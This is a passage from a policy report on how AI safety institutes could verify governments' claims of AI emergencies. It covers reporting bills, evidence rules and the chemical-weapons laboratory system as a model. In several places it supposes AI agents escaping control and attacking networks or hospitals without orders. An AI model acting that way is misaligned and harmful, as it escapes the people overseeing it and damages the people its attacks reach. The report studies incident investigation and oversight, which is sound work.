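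Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. He thought technical staff at existing safety institutions could run the channel, which might give the American centre a part in it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, expected the two sides to concentrate on incidents that injure people or do severe economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital's computers and forcing it to close.

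An early alert could keep officials from mistaking a runaway AI agent's actions for an act of war, a danger seen in RAND's exercises. If Beijing warned Washington within an hour that one of its AI agents had escaped, American officials would at least have an explanation other than a deliberate attack.

American officials would still have to decide whether to believe a Chinese warning that an AI agent had attacked without orders, because a government that had ordered the attack could send the same message. If Beijing attached the agent's instructions and logs, American investigators could check the warning by comparing them with records from the damaged network. Neither government has promised to send such instructions and logs.

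## What would make the Network usable as a verifier

Governments could fix many of the institutes' weaknesses before an emergency. Parliament and Congress could pass laws to strengthen their own institutes, and the Network's members could agree, without a treaty, on rules for joint investigations. The costs in this table are rough judgements.

| Change | Requirement it would help to meet | Who could make it | Main cost |
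|---|---|---|---|
| A legal duty to investigate | Mandate | Parliament or Congress | Investigators' salaries |
| A director whom ministers can't easily dismiss | Independence | Parliament or Congress | Less control for ministers over a body they fund |
| A duty to publish findings | Independence, published findings | Parliament or Congress | Agencies may share fewer secrets |
| Incident reports sent directly to the institute | Evidence | Parliament or Congress | Paperwork for developers, staff to read it |
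| An evidence-sharing agreement | Joint findings | The members' governments, with developers | Months of negotiation |
| A rule that the claimant's institute doesn't lead | Independence | The Network | A slower start |
| A roster of experts | Forensic skill | The Network | About one full-time post for every 20 people |
| Permission to publish dissent | Joint findings | The Network | Public quarrels between allies |

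### Laws that would protect an institute

A law could require an institute to investigate without waiting for a minister's request, as Britain's air accident investigators must. The most useful trigger would be a government's claim that an AI incident justifies exceptional powers. Its institute would then have to examine the evidence.

Such a duty could fit into Lord Clement-Jones's shutdown amendment, which British ministers rejected. As printed in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), the amendment would have let a minister order a shutdown on "reasonable grounds to believe" that an AI system had contributed to a security or operational failure that posed a catastrophic risk. The minister would have had to give Parliament reasons within seven days, but nobody else would have had to examine the evidence first. An extra line could require UK AISI to publish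 its own assessment by the same deadline, without delaying the shutdown. Seven days is a much more realistic deadline for that assessment than 72 hours.

Britain also has a precedent for protecting a director. The Office for Budget Responsibility writes the government's official economic forecasts and gets its money from the Treasury, but the chancellor needs the Commons Treasury committee's consent to appoint or dismiss its head. Parliament could give the science committee the same veto over UK AISI's director at almost no cost.

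In the United States, such a rule might not hold. Federal law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice before removing an inspector general, an official who audits a department from inside. In January 2025, Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general without notice. A judge ruled in September that he had broken the law, but did not reinstate them. A similar law for the US centre's director might at least make interference visible, and a legislator who saw the president break it would know to discount the centre's next confirmation of an emergency.

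A duty to publish should cover refusals to confirm as well as confirmations. It should also require the institute to list the records it requested but did not receive. If part of the evidence were secret, the institute could say so and state whether its conclusion depended on that part.

### The American bills

The AI Security and Innovation Act seems to have got furthest of several relevant proposals in Congress in 2026. Its sponsors introduced it in the House on 18 June, and the science committee advanced it a week later, according to the American Institute of Physics page *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026).

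The bill would write the centre's existing functions into law but would not make it an investigator. The summary in the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9363, AI Security and Innovation Act* mentions identifying risks and improving coordination, but not investigating incidents. Some legislators wanted to give the centre much more than the bill's $20 million, but Transformer reports that a procedural rule stopped them from exceeding a ceiling set by the House appropriations committee.

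It would also order a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST and give it more authority. Transformer found that some legislators had considered moving it to the Department of Energy, War or State. Energy has supercomputers and national security expertise, which an investigation could use. The NSA is part of the Department of War, so moving the centre there would put it in the same department as an agency whose evidence it might have to check.

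The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (US House of Representatives, 2 June 2026) would do more for a verifier. The bill, drafted by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would authorise $100 million for the centre. According to Cybersecurity Dive, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to retain a government-licensed private auditor, and the centre would oversee those auditors.

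Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* explains that those developers would also have to report accidents to the centre, with a penalty of $1 million per violation. The centre would then have its own source of information about incidents. But $1 million is only 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the bill's threshold, and a much smaller share for the leading developers, so some might prefer to pay rather than report. Industry critics have called the auditing and data-sharing rules too aggressive. In July, Transformer reported that nobody had formally introduced the draft and that a provision overriding state laws had left it almost no chance of passing in this Congress, although its sponsors were trying to pass parts of it separately.

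The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026), a bill from the Republican Nathaniel Moran, deals only with reporting. It would give developers seven days to report certain dangerous behaviour and security failures to the commerce secretary. The maximum penalty would be $2 million per violation, with each further day counting as a new offence, according to PolicyRisk (*AI Incident Reporting Act*). The bill would shield the reports from public disclosure, which might make developers more candid. But the secretary belongs to the administration that might be making or denying the claim of an emergency. A separate provision would partly make up for this by requiring the department to tell Congress about the most serious incidents within 48 hours, according to PYMNTS.

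The proposals set different reporting deadlines. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares the 15 days in the Great American AI Act with the 72 hours in a later proposal, the FRONTIER Act. OpenAI had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August 2026 and told Australia on 10 September. If a similar duty had covered that breach and the deadline had run from 12 August, a report would have been due on 15 August under the FRONTIER Act, 19 August under Moran's proposal and 27 August under the Great American AI Act. Even the longest deadline would have given Australia the warning two weeks earlier, provided that the US government passed it on.

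Two other proposals would build institutions. Congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) summarises a Senate bill that would put the centre into law with mostly voluntary functions. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) has proposed a statutory national hub for AI incident reports, arguing that existing databases depend on the continued support of the organisations that run them. A hub would let investigators compare a new incident with earlier ones, but checking reports is much harder than collecting them.

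Bills that have not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their supporters will have to start again.

### The British bill

Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is much closer to becoming law. The government introduced it in November 2025, and it had reached the Lords by the time of the Hugging Face breach, as UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) records. Lord Tarassenko then cited the breach among his reasons for seeking three amendments connected with statutory powers for UK AISI, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*.

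The government preferred its own amendment, which it tabled on 19 October. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reported that the Commons considered the Lords' changes on 24 November and that the bill was still before Parliament four days later.

Accounts of the new AI clause differ on how much power it would grant. Elle Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, wrote that ministers would have broad discretion to inspect developers anywhere in the world, test their systems and punish those that refused. Miller, writing after the Commons debate, described only a power to gather information when a "loss of oversight or control" of an agent causes an incident. Later regulations will fill in much of the detail. In both accounts, the government holds the powers, so UK AISI would depend on ministers to use them and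 pass on the results.

Under the wording that Miller quotes, ministers might also have to establish that a loss of control caused an incident before they could demand the logs. In the blackout case, nobody would know this at first, so the power would come too late to help. Parliament could avoid this by letting ministers act on a reasonable suspicion. Miller reports that when Chi Onwurah asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her.

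The bill might also not cover every developer whose model is involved in an emergency. Smith explains that a developer could fall within the bill as a critical supplier if an energy company used its model. But an agent that broke into the grid from outside might belong to a developer that supplied nothing to the energy company.

The government intends UK AISI to take part in incident response. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told Parliament on 12 October that the government must be able to "establish quickly what has gone wrong" when agents cause serious harm. That is close to a verifier's job. But if the response plans only require the institute to advise ministers, the public might never learn what it found.

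### Rules the Network could adopt

An agreement on evidence would do the most for joint findings. It could include the following terms:

- When one member asks for evidence, the member that receives the request has its own authorities order the holder to preserve it.
- Developers agree, in their testing agreements, that an institute may share their records with named partners after a government claims an emergency.
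- Governments write exemptions from export controls for named investigators.
- Members decide beforehand which kinds of detail a joint report may include.

The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime offers a precedent for preservation requests. Its members, including Britain and the United States, keep contact points available day and night and can ask one another to preserve computer data while a formal request goes through. The system serves criminal investigations, but an institute could ask its country's police to use it when a crime was likely.

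Britain's bill might restrict sharing within the Network. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the government wants to limit international information sharing to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes alliance. Four of the Network's ten members, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea, fall outside those groups. If the limit covers evidence about AI incidents, Britain could not share it with them without a change to the rule.

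Barring the claimant's institute from leading the verification would require only the members' consent. That institute would still do much of the practical work, because it knows the local officials and can read the language of the logs, but the lead institute would choose which records to examine and write the report. Britain would be the obvious leader for an American claim, but it relies on the US government's goodwill for access to models, so the US could pressure it. Joint leaders, such as Britain and Japan, would be harder to pressure but slower to agree.

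Few institutes could lead an investigation alone, so the Network would need a roster of experts. Training 20 people together for two weeks a year would take about as much of their time as one full-time job. The computing would cost more. METR and Redwood's inquiry at OpenAI used an estimated $400,000 worth. Members would also need to arrange security clearances in advance and check which experts had worked for which developers.

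International aviation rules offer a good way to handle dissent. The country leading a crash investigation sends its draft report to the other countries involved, which can ask for their comments to be published with the final version. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in 2019, killing 157 people, American investigators agreed with much of the Ethiopian report but thought it included too little about the crew's actions. They published their comments separately in December 2022, saying that Ethiopia had failed to include them properly. Readers could compare the two accounts, knowing that Boeing is an American company. A Network member that disagrees with a joint finding about a blackout should have the same right to comment, and should publish its reasons on the same day as the finding.

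Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* proposes a smaller step that the members could take at once: a common record of near-misses, covering the agent's task, the limit it crossed, the evidence, how people contained it and the effects. If every institute used the same form, investigators could quickly see whether a suspect agent had done something similar in another country.

### How the chemical weapons laboratories work

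The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has spent decades using government laboratories to produce findings that other governments will accept. It has a small laboratory in the Netherlands, but it sends samples from investigations to designated laboratories around the world. Many belong to governments, and some, such as Porton Down, belong to defence ministries.

A laboratory must do well in three consecutive OPCW tests to join the list, and it has to keep taking the tests to stay on it. For each test, the OPCW sends samples in which it has hidden certain chemicals and gives the laboratory 15 days to report what it finds. A laboratory fails if it reports a chemical that isn't there.

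In an investigation, OPCW inspectors try to collect the samples themselves. They seal each one and record everybody who handles it, so they can show nobody has tampered with it. Staff then divide the sample and send portions to at least two designated laboratories, which the OPCW's director-general selects. Staff may also include control samples whose contents they know. The laboratories report their results to the OPCW, which compiles them.

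This procedure lets a government laboratory serve a neutral body. Its government doesn't choose the samples or write the final report. If the laboratory gave a false answer to please its government, a laboratory in another country would probably contradict it, and a false answer on a control sample would expose it directly.

The Salisbury poisoning of 2018 shows the procedure at work. OPCW inspectors took their own samples in England, and four designated laboratories analysed them. On 14 April, two days after the OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the poison, the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that a Swiss laboratory had found traces of a different chemical, BZ. The OPCW replied that the laboratory had detected an ingredient of BZ in a control sample, where OPCW staff had put it. Lavrov had mistaken a quality check for a suppressed finding. A neutral body can't prevent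 such claims, but the OPCW could answer this one within days because it kept records of every sample.

### What the Network could copy

The proficiency tests would be the easiest part for the Network to copy. Its members would prepare logs of staged incidents, some with a rogue agent, some with a human intruder and some with files missing, and give them to institutes that hadn't been told what happened. The results would begin to replace the invented figures in the earlier examples, where an honest institute mistakenly confirmed 10% of false claims. An institute with that error rate would have less than a 5% chance of correctly rejecting 29 false claims in a row. If the Network ran two rounds a year with five false claims in each, an institute that rejected them all could show in about three years that its error rate was probably below 10%. The tests could not measure how an institute would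 behave under political pressure, because nobody's emergency powers would depend on the answer.

The Network could also have at least two institutes analyse each set of logs. It would then need an equivalent of the OPCW's staff to hold the evidence, choose the institutes and compile the results. Britain coordinates the Network but could not fill that role for a British claim. A small permanent office would be able to, and could cost far less than the OPCW, whose budget is roughly €80 million a year.

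The comparison fails because inspectors can take soil from the site of an attack themselves, whereas somebody else creates the logs and could edit or select them before anyone outside receives them. People can tamper with chemical evidence too. Inspectors took two weeks to reach the site of the April 2018 attack in Douma, Syria, and people could have interfered with it in the meantime. But removing every trace of a chemical from rubble is much harder than deleting a log file.

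Sealing logs early would help investigators tell later whether they were the ones that existed at the time. Every hour, an operator could calculate a digital fingerprint of its logs, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and send it to an outside body. This would cost very little and reveal nothing about the logs' contents. An operator could still record false entries, so investigators would also want the victim's records. The TechRadar article advises companies to keep such records where an agent can't reach them.

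Access to the model is a harder problem. A laboratory can keep its portion of a chemical sample in a locked room, but an institute often tests a model that runs on the developer's computers, and the developer or its government can cut off access during the test. The members could ask developers to keep an exact copy of any suspect model available for investigators. Developers would reasonably worry about theft if someone else held that copy, but a copy they held themselves would still be subject to their government's orders.

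The OPCW also has a treaty that obliges its 193 member states, including Russia and China, to accept inspections. The Network has ten members and no inspectors. Even in Salisbury, where the host cooperated, the laboratories' results came about three weeks after the inspectors collected their samples.

### Would developers stop cooperating?

New duties could damage the work the institutes already do well. If the people who test a company's unreleased models might later publish evidence of its negligence, the company's lawyers would tell it to share less. The institutes could then lose their knowledge of new models.

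Smith raises a related concern about the British clause, arguing that Britain depends on foreign models and that regulation slows access to them. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. The EU's higher figure is consistent with its AI Act discouraging some releases, but the gap is only four percentage points, and other laws or commercial decisions may explain part of it. The figures also cover public releases, so they are weak evidence of whether developers would refuse to let an institute test a model.

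Separate teams for testing and investigation would answer part of the objection. Testers would continue to work with developers in confidence. Investigators would have their own manager, handle incidents, and see test results only under rules the developer knew beforehand. UK AISI has enough technical staff to try this. The much smaller US centre might have to use the same people for both jobs or borrow investigators from elsewhere.

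Keeping reports of near-misses away from regulators would also help. American pilots can report mistakes in confidence to a system that NASA has run since 1976. The aviation regulator pays for it, but chose NASA to run it because pilots were unlikely to trust the body that could take away their licences. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty, though the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. An institute with no power to fine anyone could run a similar system for AI developers.

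Limiting the institute to technical findings would reassure developers further. The institute would report whether the logs showed an AI agent at work and whether anyone had instructed it, and leave blame to regulators and courts. American law bars the National Transportation Safety Board's crash reports from lawsuits for damages, and legislators could protect an institute's reports in the same way. But no rule would make an investigation harmless to a developer at fault, because a finding that nobody instructed the agent would still help a victim's lawyers work out whom to sue.

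The objection is strongest against giving the institutes power to punish developers, and much weaker against giving them a duty to check governments' claims about developers. A company would want someone credible to clear its model if a government had wrongly blamed it. Refusing investigative duties would not guarantee the institutes access to models. UK AISI had no investigative duties in September 2026, when the White House asked developers to withhold their new models from it.

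A technical body's role can also expand. For its first two decades, the OPCW generally established whether someone had used a chemical weapon and left others to determine who. In June 2018 its members voted 82 to 24, over Russia's objections, to let it identify those responsible for attacks in Syria. Developers might fear that an institute's role would expand in the same way, and a law limiting that role would protect them better than a minister's promise.
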